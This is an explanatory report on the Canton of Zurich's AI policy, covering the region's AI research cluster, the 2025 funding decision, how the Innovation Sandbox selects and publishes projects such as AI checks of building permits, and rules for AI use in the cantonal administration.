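# The Canton of Zurich's AI Innovation Sandbox and the Zurich AI cluster

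## Who does AI in Zurich, and what the canton pays for

Zurich is the most populous of Switzerland's 26 cantons, or states. Its capital, also called Zurich, has two large research universities, and Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other technology companies have offices in or near the city. Since 2022 the canton's economic affairs office has run the Innovation Sandbox for AI, where companies and public bodies test AI applications and settle the legal questions that the tests raise. Participants get legal guidance, public data and partners for trials, but no exemption from the law.

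The cantonal government regards the sandbox as a model for Switzerland and other countries. A good deal of Zurich's standing in AI predates the canton's AI policy, which matters to anyone thinking of copying the sandbox. Much of it goes back to a federal university and to Google.

### Who decides and who spends

Each canton has its own government, parliament, laws and budget. In Zurich the executive is the Government Council (Regierungsrat), whose seven members each head a department. The parliament, the Cantonal Council (Kantonsrat), passes laws and votes on the budget every year. It can also use a request called a postulate to oblige the government to examine a matter and report back. The department for economic affairs includes the Office for Economy (Amt für Wirtschaft), whose business promotion division runs the sandbox.

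On 9 April 2025, the Government Council approved the department for economic affairs' request for CHF 2.9 million to strengthen Zurich as a place for AI. The Office for Economy bears the cost on its own account. The decision, *Stärkung des KI-Standorts Zürich, neue Ausgabe* (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, 2025), states that the sum was missing from the financial plan for 2025 to 2028 and that the canton could not offset it with savings. It therefore had to go into the following plan. The decision does not refer the spending to the Cantonal Council, which has a say when it votes on the yearly budgets.

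ETH Zurich is a technical university owned by the federal government. It houses the ETH AI Center and helps lead the Swiss AI Initiative. The University of Zurich belongs to the canton and covers the full range of subjects, from medicine to law.

### The older laboratories

IBM came first, founding its Zurich laboratory in 1956 and later moving it to Rüschlikon, a municipality on the lake south of the city. Physicists there won Nobel Prizes in 1986 for the scanning tunnelling microscope and in 1987 for high-temperature superconductors, so the region had first-rate industrial research decades before machine learning became a business. More recently, IBM has brought a drone inspection project to the sandbox.

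Google opened an office in Zurich in 2004. By about 2024, some 5,000 people of 85 nationalities worked there, according to *Google in Greater Zurich* by Greater Zurich Area, the agency that markets the region to foreign companies. They work on Google Search, YouTube, Google Cloud and cybersecurity as well as AI, so the total doesn't show how many are AI researchers.

Google's AI research in Zurich dates from June 2016, when Google Research announced a dedicated European group for machine learning there (Fortune, 2016). The Zurich office was already the company's largest engineering office outside the United States. Google had a little over 2,000 people in the city when it took on enough space along the Limmat for 5,000. Google's *Zurich calling* described the site as the company's European base for machine learning research and its application. One Zurich team builds Co-Scientist, a system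 in which several AI agents based on Google's Gemini models propose, debate and refine scientific hypotheses. Google's *Software Engineer III, Cloud AI Research, Co-Scientist* (2026), a vacancy posted on 4 August 2026, was for another engineer on that team.

Greater Zurich Area's *Anthropic in Greater Zurich* lists Microsoft among the companies with research centres in the region, along with IBM, Google, Meta, Apple, Huawei, Disney, Boston Dynamics, NVIDIA and Sony. The list is fair evidence that Microsoft does research there, but a poor guide to how much. It gives no dates or staff numbers, and an agency that recruits companies has an incentive to make it long.

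### OpenAI and Anthropic

Accounts differ on whether the two newest offices date from 2024 or 2025, partly because announcements and openings fell on either side of the new year. OpenAI's dates from 2024. The company announced the office on 4 December 2024 and named three researchers who would work there: Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai. The Swiss Times' *Company behind ChatGPT opens office in Zurich* (2024) reported the announcement the same day. According to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in OODA Loop's *Meta Poaches Three OpenAI Researchers*, the three set up the office in late 2024.

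Anthropic opened its Zurich office in 2025. The company wrote that its "small research-focused office in Zurich" had opened "earlier this year", in a statement that can be dated to April 2025 from UKTN's *Anthropic expands London team in European push* (2025). Greater Zurich Area places the announcement in November 2024, and its article on OpenAI's arrival already described Anthropic as established in the city. The company's own account should count for more than the agency's. Davies (2025) reported in February, in *Anthropic poaches Google DeepMind talent to lead new European office*, that Neil Houlsby would lead the office.

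All four of these researchers came from Google DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary. Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai had helped to develop the Vision Transformer, according to The Decoder, and Houlsby was a co-author of the same 2020 paper on it. The Vision Transformer cuts an image into small patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. That made it a natural starting point for multimodal models, which handle images or sound together with text. OpenAI hired its three researchers to do multimodal work. Anthropic's team was to work on large language models and the infrastructure behind them, with a focus on multimodal abilities, according to Greater Zurich Area.

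So former Google colleagues started both offices. Apple had also hired AI specialists away from Google for a laboratory in Zurich, the Financial Times reported in 2024. ETH's role was less direct, since none of the four founding researchers came straight from a university post. Still, Greater Zurich Area credits ETH and the University of Zurich with a strong supply of talent, and Houlsby told the agency that people can meet AI researchers over a beer if they stay near ETH.

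In June 2025, a little over six months after OpenAI announced its Zurich office, Meta hired all three of the office's founding researchers for its "superintelligence" group, according to Reuters' *Meta hires three OpenAI researchers, WSJ reports* (2025). An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that they had left. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the week before that Meta was offering his staff bonuses of $100 million, according to DealStreetAsia's *Meta poaches three OpenAI researchers for 'superintelligence team'*. Beyer denied having received such a bonus and, as The Decoder reported, said he would stay in Zurich. The departures were therefore a smaller loss for the city than for OpenAI, since at least one of the three only changed employer.

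OpenAI founded its Zurich office for research. Its current work there is uncertain, but its careers page in August 2026 suggests that the office now also serves customers. The page advertised a "Forward Deployed Engineer" in Zurich to help customers use the company's models. Another post, *Strategic Delivery Lead, International Public Sector*, involved work with governments and could be based in London, Zurich or Munich. Research vacancies that listed a single city were in San Francisco or London. Many other vacancies gave only the number of locations, which may include Zurich, so the page does not prove that research there has stopped.

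About 20 people state on LinkedIn that they work on AI development for Anthropic in Zurich, and about half of them joined in the six months before November 2026, according to Inside IT's *Anthropic mietet 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2026). The count misses anyone without a LinkedIn profile, but it gives the order of magnitude. Anthropic's London office had about 200 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office* (2026).

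Anthropic has also reportedly rented some 2,500 square metres in the Fraumünsterpost, Zurich's former main post office. Estate agents estimate that the space has room for about 150 desks, and it should be ready in the first half of 2027. The newspaper Tages-Anzeiger reported the lease, citing unnamed sources. Netzwoche's *Anthropic mietet Büros für rund 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2025) notes in an update of November 2026 that Anthropic declined to comment. The property firm Colliers has confirmed only that an international technology company took a space of that size. Even if the lease is as reported, the number of desks does not show how many people Anthropic will hire. The company is certainly trying to attract staff, and Benn (2026), in *Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich*, found it offering salaries of up to CHF 680,000 a year.

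### The April 2025 decision

In its case for the spending, the Government Council called the density of AI talent in Zurich one of the highest in Europe and attributed this mainly to the region's universities, research institutes and quality of life. It counted the arrival of OpenAI, Anthropic and Boston Dynamics as successes, but said that local firms face difficulties. According to the government, start-ups lack capital, data and computing infrastructure when they try to grow, and they struggle to find partners abroad and adapt to foreign rules. It said that small and medium-sized companies often lack the means and skills to use AI, and cited an index by the network equipment maker Cisco as evidence that they use it less than the European average.

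The CHF 2.9 million therefore goes to four measures, mostly for firms that are already in the canton.

| Measure (CHF) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for AI start-ups | 150,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 | 700,000 |
| AI use in small and medium-sized firms | 200,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 250,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Innovation Sandbox | 200,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 950,000 |
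| Public dialogue | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| All measures | 600,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 700,000 | 2,900,000 |

Start-ups are to get coaching, contacts, data and advice on regulation. The plan includes no grants or investments, although the government had identified capital as one of the shortages. Smaller firms are to test applications together, such as predictive maintenance or automated office processes, and share what they learn in workshops and networks. They can also have their readiness for AI assessed. The sandbox money expands the programme and replaces seed funding that ran out in mid-2026. The public dialogue consists of events where residents can raise questions and worries about AI, and the government says it will use the results in the other measures. The Office for Economy may spend part of the total on temporary staff to coordinate the work.

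One existing programme shows what the second measure could look like. The Office for Economy and the Swiss Data Science Center, a national research centre, offer small firms a free one-year course that ends in prototypes and pilot projects. According to the Canton of Zurich's *AI innovation program for SMEs*, the first group of firms produced two pieces of software that anyone may use commercially: a forecasting model for data that change over time, and a system that lets a language model answer questions from a company's own documents. The canton scheduled the next round for September 2026. Its announcement does not mention the April 2025 money, so the course may have a separate budget.

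Zurich's programme costs an average of CHF 725,000 a year, which is modest by Swiss standards. The Government Council noted that the canton of Vaud supports the Swiss Data Science Center with CHF 7.5 million and that St. Gallen has set aside CHF 5.4 million for a start-up accelerator. The top of Anthropic's advertised salary range comes close to the programme's average annual cost, and the newspaper estimates the company's rent in the old post office at about CHF 2 million a year.

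### What the canton can and cannot have caused

The big laboratories were all in Zurich before the April 2025 money, so it cannot have brought them there. The decision describes OpenAI and Anthropic as already settled. The sandbox is a better candidate because it began work more than two years before either office opened, but there is little other evidence for it. In public, both companies explained their choice by describing Zurich as a technology centre with excellent AI research. Companies praise every city where they open an office, so these statements deserve only limited weight on their own, but the hiring supports them. Both companies opened in Zurich with Google DeepMind researchers who had made their careers there, and Houlsby had lived in the region for over ten years. The companies most likely chose Zurich because the researchers they wanted to hire were already there.

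Greater Zurich Area also credits Switzerland's "thoughtful approach to regulation". This may have helped, but the agency exists to promote the location, and most of the credit would go to the federal government, which makes the data protection law for private companies. ETH is also federal. The canton has a stronger claim to credit for its own long-term spending. It funds the University of Zurich and helps provide the schools, hospitals and public transport that account for much of the area's quality of life. These plausibly encourage researchers to stay, but they took generations to build, so a government that wants an AI cluster within one term of office cannot copy them.

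The canton has more ways to help local firms. Within a budget of this size, it can open its own data and offices for trials, pay for courses, and bring together companies that would not otherwise meet. It can do much less about capital, foreign markets or wages. The cluster's success may even make the wage problem worse, because a start-up that needs a machine learning engineer now recruits in the same city as Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Government Council did not discuss that possibility, though it listed the arrivals and the start-ups' difficulties close together.

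The canton must evaluate the four measures by the end of 2028 so that it can plan for the period from 2030, when it expects partners from business and research to carry most of the running costs. The first projects with smaller firms start in 2027, so the evaluation will have at most two years of results. The decision sets no numerical targets, only "first successes" with start-ups, with AI use in smaller firms and with partnerships. AI is already growing in the city, so there will almost certainly be some of each by 2028, with or without the programme. To find out whether the programme made a difference, the Office for Economy would have to record how participating firms stood before they joined and later compare them with similar firms that applied but did not get a place, or that joined a year afterwards. The course for small firms admits participants in yearly rounds, so it could supply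 this comparison cheaply if someone starts collecting the figures before the first projects begin.

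## How the Innovation Sandbox selects, tests and publishes projects

The sandbox has the longest record of the four measures in the April 2025 decision. Its team has completed ten projects since 2022 and published a report on each, so outsiders can see what participants received and what resulted.

### What kind of sandbox it is

According to the Canton of Zurich's *Innovation Sandbox for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Innovation Sandbox combines the legal guidance offered by a regulatory sandbox with the data offered by an open data sandbox. Neither of those types offers both. The programme also differs from what programmers usually mean by a sandbox, which is a closed technical environment for trying out code, and from what lawyers tend to mean, which is a period in which a company may test a product outside the normal rules while an authority watches.

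The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, relays a slightly different classification by the Datasphere Initiative, which tracks sandboxes worldwide. The classification has three types: regulatory sandboxes, operational sandboxes, which host data and infrastructure for tests, and hybrids of the two. Zurich's sandbox comes closest to a hybrid, though it has no central technical infrastructure and no regulator in charge. The Datasphere Initiative's *AI Sandboxes and the Private Sector* (2026) counts 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries.

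Some sandboxes rely on experimentation clauses, which let an authority lift certain rules for a test, or on no-action letters, in which a regulator promises not to pursue a company over a particular project. Zurich had neither for AI. According to the Canton of Zurich's *Play & Learn*, the final report on the first round, the steering committee chose to work within existing law rather than wait for new legislation. The first call for projects opened only five months after the formal launch. However, nobody can use the sandbox to test a promising idea that is currently illegal, and the canton now wants politicians to clarify whether such tests should be possible under strict supervision.

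Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, companies use a sandbox to test AI under official supervision. Zurich's Office for Economy does not supervise AI. It can involve the competent authorities, but its guidelines do not bind them. Participants receive a well-informed legal opinion rather than a ruling.

### From the call to the guideline

Each round begins with a public call, open for two to three months. Applicants describe their organisation and idea in an online form, which the canton kept short because sandbox teams abroad had warned that their own demanding applications put people off. An applicant must be based in Switzerland, bring its own AI technology and staff, submit only one project and agree to publish the results, apart from code and other intellectual property. Participants receive no money, since the canton fears that payment would attract organisations for the wrong reasons,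 but the programme's budget covers extras such as hardware, legal expertise and outside technical firms.

Every applicant then has a 30-minute interview about its motives and expertise. *Build & Share*, the Canton of Zurich's final report on the second round, says that a purely written procedure would not show how mature a project is. The team found generic health chatbots less suitable, as well as service firms without a concrete use in mind.

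The steering committee draws its members from eight institutions, including cantonal offices, the ETH AI Center and a law centre at the University of Zurich. It rates each application from "very low" to "very high" on ten criteria:

- readiness for testing
- potential to clarify legal questions
- use of public-sector data
- benefit to society
- benefit to Zurich as a centre of innovation
- transferability to other fields
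- relevance to public administration
- technical feasibility
- other feasibility, such as access to data and political sensitivity
- whether the project needs the sandbox at all

All ten criteria count equally, which gives the last one too little weight. A mature and useful project can win a place even if it would have gone ahead anyway, and its success is then weak evidence of the sandbox's effect.

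The search for a test partner, the public body or operator that lends its data, staff or premises, generally starts after selection. All sides agree on intellectual property early on. Companies keep ownership of what they bring, which stays confidential, while jointly developed findings that give nobody a competitive advantage are meant for publication. The trial or legal analysis usually takes nine to twelve months. Projects must still go through the normal political process, so a test in a city may need a resolution from its council. The team publishes a guideline in German and English once every participant has approved the contents, and sometimes also releases data or a prototype.

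| Round | Applications | Projects started | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2024 | 21 | 7 | 5 |
| 2024–2026 | 24 | 8 | 5 |
| From 2026 | 57 | 8 | Under way since September 2026 |

Applications more than doubled in 2026 but the number of places did not change, so about one applicant in seven got in, compared with one in three before. Most of the 45 proposals in the first two rounds came from start-ups. Only one came from financial services, although Zurich is a financial centre. The canton suspects that such firms already have the data and legal expertise they need. In 2026 most applications came from health, followed by core public administration, then construction and planning, according to the Canton of Zurich's press release of 2 June, *KI-Sandbox* (2026). The eight projects now under way include live speech translation for public employees, AI agents that check applications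 for public services, and avatars that inform patients before medical decisions.

### The ten completed projects

In the first round, the team completed these five:

- Smart parking: Parquery's image recognition finds free public parking spaces in the city of Frauenfeld.
- Autonomous systems: a self-driving tractor from Lonomy and a lawnmower from Ronovatec served as cases for a legal guideline.
- Infrastructure maintenance: IBM Research's software looked for cracks in drone images of the military runway at Dübendorf.
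- Machine translation: Neur.on and Textshuttle worked with the commercial register of the canton of Schwyz and Zurich's integration office.
- AI in education: Herby Vision's app corrects handwritten maths and spelling exercises.

The second round added five more:

- Medical documentation: MPAssist's software for writing medical reports served as the case for a legal guideline.
- Digital eye clinic: a Zurich city hospital tested AI that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease.
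- Building permits: Nokema and its partners tested AI on real applications from the city of Kloten.
- Bridge monitoring: sensors from irmos technologies recorded the load of passing trains on a railway bridge in Wädenswil.
- Inspection robots: ANYbotics' robots served as the case for a guide to EU rules on AI and machinery.

The final report of May 2026 lists three second-round applications that the canton tested under real conditions, on eye disease, building permits and the bridge. It states that the other two, MPAssist and ANYbotics, received legal analysis only. The press release of June 2026 states that all five were tested, but the final report is the better source because it also explains why the two trials fell through. In the building permit test, "real conditions" meant real documents, but the prototype had no connection to the official platform for permit applications.

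A legal analysis can still be useful to a manufacturer before it designs a vehicle. The team found that the tractor and the lawnmower face the same requirements as cars and lorries, even though they were built mainly for private land and would cross public roads only occasionally.

### Building permits in detail

In January 2024, Sonja Rueff-Frenkel and other members of the Cantonal Council submitted a postulate on AI in building permits. They asked how AI could reduce the authorities' workload and speed up the procedure, and whether the law would have to change. The Government Council answered on 25 March 2026 in the Canton of Zurich's *Beschluss des Kantonsrates zum Postulat KR-Nr. 40/2024 betreffend KI im Baubewilligungsverfahren* (2026), which draws on two studies. One, commissioned by the canton's building department from FHNW, a university of applied sciences, covered the whole procedure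 from the first enquiry to the final inspection. The other was the sandbox's practical trial of one part of the procedure.

Nokema, a planning firm, proposed the sandbox project. Byte Studio developed the software, Gossweiler Ingenieure contributed knowledge of how permits work in practice, and Kloten provided several real applications with the applicants' consent. The Canton of Zurich's *AI for building permits* describes how the team first measured what AI models can read from a plan. The team wrote test questions about the documents for an apartment building and set a correct answer to each. It then put the questions to eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, three times each to see whether the answers stayed the same. A separate AI model scored the answers from 0 to 10 against the correct ones. The team ran 3,336 tests in total,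 which means there were 139 questions if every model got every question.

The models handled spatial relations and context well, and could generally identify which way a balcony faces or what type of plan they were given. If the image was sharp enough, they could also read floor areas, scales and roof shapes. They were inconsistent at measuring distances, such as the gap between a building and the edge of its plot, and could not reliably check whether partial dimensions add up to the stated total. They made mistakes when counting windows on a complicated façade, but could count fire doors once these were marked in colour. The Canton of Zurich's German original, *KI bei Baubewilligungen* (2026), is a better source for these results than the English translation, which mistakenly lists information extraction as a strength in place of spatial understanding.

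A single query cost between 0.1 and 2 centimes, and a thorough pre-check with many steps cost less than CHF 2 per application. These figures exclude the staff time needed to introduce and monitor the system, so the canton doubts that AI is worthwhile for checks that take an official very little time. The eight models, all from 2025, varied considerably in accuracy, consistency, speed and cost, and no model was best on every measure. The team published the comparison without naming the models because it had tested too few applications to support a ranking. A municipality therefore can't use the comparison to choose a supplier, but it can copy the method. It would have to repeat the tests anyway, because the models' makers have since released stronger ones.

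For the prototype, the team chose a narrower task, the notification procedure. This lets people report small projects such as solar panels, heat pumps or charging stations and build them without a formal permit, provided that they meet the legal requirements. Choosing the right procedure takes time because it depends on the site, and the documents are often incomplete. The prototype deals with both problems in four steps:

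1. The applicant enters the address.
2. The applicant picks one of eight types of project. The software looks up the site in official maps and works out which of four procedures applies. If several restrictions overlap, the most demanding procedure counts.
3. The applicant uploads the documents. The software checks whether they are complete, and AI looks for errors such as a wrong scale or a heat pump missing from the plan.
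4. The applicant downloads a report, corrects the documents and submits them to the authority.

The team kept generative AI out of the second step. The canton already has a table that assigns a procedure to each combination of project and site, and ordinary if-then rules can apply it. With these rules, the same address and project always give the same answer, and an official can point to the rule behind it, which matters because authorities must give reasons for their decisions. A language model may answer the same question differently each time. If it were right 95 percent of the time, one applicant in twenty would start the wrong procedure, even though the table gives the right one.

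AI is more useful where nobody can write down the rule in advance. In one example, the applicant had to show that a solar panel reflects little light, and the model identified "AR-Glas" in the manufacturer's data sheet as anti-reflective glass.

The case for rules is convincing, but it rests on this reasoning rather than on a direct comparison with AI models. The 3,336 tests compared how well AI models read plans, and did not compare the models with rules on choosing a procedure. FHNW also concluded that many improvements need no generative AI and that the largest short-term gains lie in the early phase, when people prepare and submit their applications. Its conclusion adds some support, though FHNW staff also advised the sandbox project. Rules are also limited by the data behind them. The official register of land restrictions lacks some municipal lists of protected buildings, and municipalities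 interpret the same provision differently.

Under current law, the competent authority must decide which procedure applies and may not leave the decision to either kind of software. It is responsible for any error caused by incorrect software output. Even a voluntary pre-check could make the authority liable if applicants had good reason to trust the result, so the canton's legal experts advise labelling it clearly as non-binding.

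Two years after the postulate, the Government Council asked parliament to close it. The Council wants the responsible offices to examine and rank the findings before anyone decides whether to build them into eBaugesucheZH, the platform that becomes compulsory for all applications in April 2027. The studies gave parliament useful evidence about the technology, but the Council wrote that neither gives a concrete answer on new legislation.

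### Medical documentation, where no trial was possible

MPAssist's software turns doctors' dictation into structured reports, a task that current speech recognition and language models can handle. Data protection law was an obstacle to testing it with patient data in a public hospital. The Canton of Zurich's *AI in medical documentation* (December 2025) explains the law at the time. Private practices are subject to the federal data protection act, while public hospitals are subject to the canton's Information and Data Protection Act (IDG). The IDG requires a legal basis for processing personal data and accepts consent only in exceptional cases. Public hospitals must also submit an AI project to the data protection officer before using it.

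Stephanie Volz of the University of Zurich, who worked on the guideline, calls legally compliant anonymisation of medical reports "practically unfeasible". Even without a name, a rare disease, a treatment date and an age can identify a patient in a small hospital. Deleting all such details would leave a report of little use.

The team wrote a legal guideline instead and invited more than ten start-ups to discuss the rules with the data protection authority, which AI companies rarely get to meet. This probably helped the sector more than one trial would have, because many companies were already piloting similar tools, and each healthcare provider was paying for its own legal review and reaching its own conclusions. The Canton of Zurich reports that the guideline quickly became a reference in the health system, but gives no figures.

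The eye clinic project shows that some trials can use sensitive health data. No commercial product met the hospital's requirements, so the team built a platform from open-source software and ran the AI models locally. Keeping the data in the building seems to have made the trial possible, though it may also have helped that reading retinal images is a narrower task than processing whole medical reports.

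### How projects fail

The team did not complete five of the 15 projects it started in the first two rounds. In four cases it could not secure a test partner. A global technology firm was supposed to share mobility data for a model of CO2 emissions but lacked the staff, and a government office agreed to test a search tool for legal documents but later withdrew. In the second round the team gave up on an exam preparation platform, chatbots for heavily regulated fields and the detection of deepfakes (faked images or recordings of people). Two of these projects lacked a partner, and the third was a research project that needed money the sandbox does not provide.

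Some projects that went ahead also had problems with partners. The bridge project began with a municipal footbridge, lost its partner and moved to a railway bridge owned by a different operator. ANYbotics never found a site for its robots. Herby Vision waited several months for access to primary schools.

Anyone copying the programme could avoid some of this by signing up public bodies before the call, along with the data and staff time they will offer, and then inviting companies to apply for those places. This would be better than requiring applicants to name a test partner before selection, which would also help but would shut out start-ups without contacts in government, the ones that need the sandbox most.

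The long gap between calls is another problem. The canton puts it at about a year and a half, but it appears to be nearly two years, based on the calls of 2022, 2024 and 2026. No project can start between calls, so a company that just misses a deadline may have an outdated product by the next one. The canton wants more frequent calls and a help desk for simpler legal questions, but the current round again began with a single call.

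### What it costs and what it has achieved

Until mid-2026, the Zurich Metropolitan Area Association, which links eight cantons, paid CHF 125,000 a year for the programme, and the canton paid the programme leader's salary, according to the Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich. The April 2025 funding, at most CHF 250,000 a year, has since replaced the association's share. If the association paid from the start of 2022, each of the ten completed projects cost it about CHF 56,000. That is cheap, but it excludes the salary and the time that companies, test partners and authorities contributed.

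Some results have lasted. Frauenfeld has kept and expanded its parking system, and several cantons now use the commercial-register translation software that Schwyz tested. IBM Research turned the runway images into an annotated dataset. Anyone can download it from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, and use it to test inspection software. Using drones in everyday runway maintenance would require staff training and new procedures, which the project did not cover.

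Outsiders can check that these uses of the technology are real, but it is harder to tell whether they needed the sandbox. Parquery already had a working product, and the team found that most of the difficulties in Frauenfeld involved power supplies, cameras and property owners. The sandbox may have helped most by settling the data protection questions, and other cities can now look up the answers.

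The canton also claims to have influenced federal policy. A member of the Council of States, the upper house of the Swiss parliament, modelled a postulate on AI testing environments on the programme, and the chamber adopted it. The canton says its work also contributed to the federal government's decision to make sandboxes part of its AI policy. The postulate is good evidence that the idea spread beyond the canton. The claim about the federal government's decision is plausible, but many governments were setting up AI sandboxes at the time, so Zurich was not the only available example.

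Most of this evidence comes from the programme itself. Raphael von Thiessen, who leads it, wrote the first final report and co-wrote the second with Lukas Willi, a project leader. Both reports discuss failures openly, which makes them more credible, but neither was designed to measure what would have happened without the sandbox. The programme received outside recognition when it won a Digital Economy Award in 2025, but this does not replace an evaluation.

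Other governments face the same difficulty. On 30 September 2026 the canton and the Datasphere Initiative held the International AI Sandbox Forum in Zurich, and published a report on it in November. The preliminary agenda, the Datasphere Initiative's *International AI Sandbox Forum* (2026), lists invited speakers from places including Singapore, Brazil, Dubai and Utah, and a working group on how to ensure, measure and communicate a sandbox's impact.

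The Office for Economy could compare participants with rejected applicants here too, by asking the 49 it turned away in 2026 whether their projects went ahead without the sandbox. The committee chose the stronger proposals, so the comparison would somewhat overstate the sandbox's effect. But if most of the rejected projects had found a test partner on their own, the canton would learn that its help mattered less than it thinks.

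## Rules, tools and a register for AI in the cantonal administration

The canton's own offices face many of the same questions that companies bring to the sandbox. An office that wants to use AI needs a legal basis and a risk assessment. It then has to test the software, train its staff and tell the public about the system. Zurich commissioned guidance on the legal basis and risk assessment before its offices used much AI. The law that makes disclosure compulsory did not pass parliament until March 2026.

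### Legal basis and risk

The State Chancellery (Staatskanzlei), the government's staff office, commissioned a study from Nadja Braun Binder, a professor of public law at the University of Basel, and AlgorithmWatch, a non-governmental organisation that examines automated decisions. The 100-page study, *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Verwaltung* (Braun Binder, Spielkamp and colleagues, 2021), sets out the legal and ethical conditions for AI in the administration.

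A lecture by the Staatskanzlei des Kantons Zürich (2024) summarised the legal requirements in two steps. An office first asks whether it may use AI at all. The law must provide a basis for what the state does, and the use must be proportionate and in the public interest. If the office has no authority to use a system, using it is unlawful even if the system is accurate and fair. The office then asks how to design the system, which must treat people equally and must not lead to arbitrary decisions.

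AlgorithmWatch turned the ethical part into a tool for authorities elsewhere. Loi, Mätzener and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector*, start from four ethical principles: respect for autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and beneficence, which means doing good. They add control, transparency and accountability as the means of achieving them. An office applies these principles in two stages:

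1. It answers a list of yes-or-no questions about the system. If no answer points to a risk, the project counts as low-risk. The checklist then recommends that the office document its answers, but does not require it.
2. Otherwise it writes a transparency report. The answers that raised concerns determine which further questions the report must cover.

Loi and colleagues argue that each system needs its own assessment, and they reject rating whole categories of software in advance. An office therefore can't approve a chatbot merely because most chatbots are harmless. They also recommend that the law require authorities to assess each system before and during use, and to publish the results in a register of all such systems. The weakness is that the office fills in the list itself, so an office that overlooks or ignores a risk can end up with a low-risk rating and no report.

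### Trying the checklist on a real case

The State Chancellery and the canton's Statistical Office then tried the checklist on the sorting of requests from the Cantonal Council. The Chancellery receives 10 to 15 of these a week and has to decide whether to answer each one itself or pass it to one of the seven departments. *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Verwaltung* (Ruiz Palmero, Stadler and colleagues, 2023), a pilot report with the same main title as the 2021 study, describes software that suggests a department and leaves the decision to staff.

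A lawyer at the Chancellery checked the legal basis before work began. General provisions were enough, including the constitutional requirement of an efficient administration and the canton's statistics act, because the software used no sensitive personal data and did not affect anyone's rights. The project also passed the checklist easily, since at worst a request would go to the wrong department and be delayed until someone redirected it. The team therefore rated the project low-risk and did not have to write a transparency report.

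That outcome was almost certain because the team had deliberately chosen a case without legal or ethical risks. This was a sensible way to learn, and the team found that the questions made its members more alert to such risks. But the pilot can't show whether the checklist would identify a dangerous system, or whether an office can write a useful transparency report. Loi and colleagues work through a hard case, software that assesses the risk posed by criminal offenders, but their example is fictional.

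The technical results were mixed. The team trained a language model on 8,470 past requests, each labelled with the department responsible. The model picked the right department for 92.5 percent of the requests held back for testing. At 10 to 15 requests a week, that is about one wrong suggestion a week. The report gives no error rate for the staff who sort the requests now and no figure for time saved, so it is hard to tell whether the software would be an improvement. The training data also contained outdated department labels, because responsibilities had moved between departments over the years and the team found no automatic way to correct the old records.

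There was much less data for sorting requests within departments. The justice department had only 340 usable cases for the first step, and the model's accuracy of 73 percent was too low for the results to be useful. The team also tried a method that needs no past decisions and instead compares each request with 129 official descriptions of departmental responsibilities. Its accuracy was an estimated 73 percent, and it took about four minutes per request on a basic server. Ruiz Palmero and colleagues warn that the true figure is probably lower, because they counted any topic from the right department as correct, even an irrelevant one.

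The prototype was never connected to the records system in which staff handle these requests. That system is proprietary, so connecting to it would have required the manufacturer's help, and the canton also lacked suitable servers for regular use. The team recommended open-source software where possible, better computing equipment, a central contact point for legal and ethical questions, and a public register listing projects from the pilot stage onward. It also recommended transparency reports for low-risk applications, which goes further than the checklist it had applied.

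### What staff may use

ChatGPT was already publicly available when the pilot report came out, and the canton needed a rule for its staff. In August 2023 the finance department and the State Chancellery issued a guidance sheet on online AI generators. It mainly covers text generators that the canton does not control, but also applies to tools that generate images or code. Staff may use these tools only with public data.

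The rule is easy to remember and needs no case-by-case legal review, but it excludes much of the work an official might want help with, such as summarising a confidential file. Compliance is also hard to check. In December 2025, answering a question from three members of the Cantonal Council, the government said it assumed that many employees were using commercial tools, for example for research or brainstorming, but that it was still looking into technical ways to check whether they respected data protection rules (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, *KI in der kantonalen Verwaltung*, 2025).

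The members believed that staff in the building, tax and justice departments already used AI in the records system every day. The government replied that, as far as it knew, no AI was directly integrated there. Only a few tools made for the canton were in regular use:

- The State Archives use AI to read handwriting in historical documents and to search four central series of records by meaning.
- The Statistical Office checks election and referendum results for implausible figures.
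- The unemployment insurance fund checks its own calculations of insured earnings.

The last of these is the most sensitive, because insured earnings determine how much benefit a person receives. In addition to the applications in regular use, the Statistical Office had led about 15 successful proofs of concept, small trials that show whether an application can work. About as many applications were still being tested, including search functions, document checks and chatbots. In the first half of 2025, about 100 employees from all departments tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. The government called this trial a success without giving measurements, and had not yet decided whether to introduce the software.

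Training had reached more employees than the tools had. The canton estimates that its courses reached at least 2,500 employees. They include an online introduction with modules on law and ethics, a webinar on writing prompts, and a one-day seminar for managers on AI as a member of the team. It is hard to tell what people learned, because the canton collected feedback only occasionally, for instance through a form at the end of an online discussion series. The pilot team had also recommended a contact point for questions about AI, which had been running as a trial since September 2024 and receives about two enquiries a week.

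### SynerKI: from trials to regular use

Zurich was good at starting trials and slow to turn them into services. On 1 July 2026 the Government Council approved SynerKI, a project to coordinate AI across the administration and build a shared platform. According to Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich's *Künstliche Intelligenz (Projekt SynerKI, Umsetzung, Stellenpläne, gebundene Ausgabe, wiederkehrende gebundene Ausgabe)* (2026), several units had launched AI projects without consistent coordination, and nobody had systematically involved the departments. The new arrangement divides the work among existing offices:

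| Office | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| State Chancellery | Coordination, standards, legal advice, list of AI uses, operation of the public register |
| Office for Informatics | Shared platform, technical operation and support |
| Office for Statistics and Data | Pilot projects, advice on data science and ethics |
| Personnel Office | Training for staff and managers |

Each department sends representatives to an expert group. About 30 volunteers will also receive training so that they can help colleagues in their own units and spot risks early.

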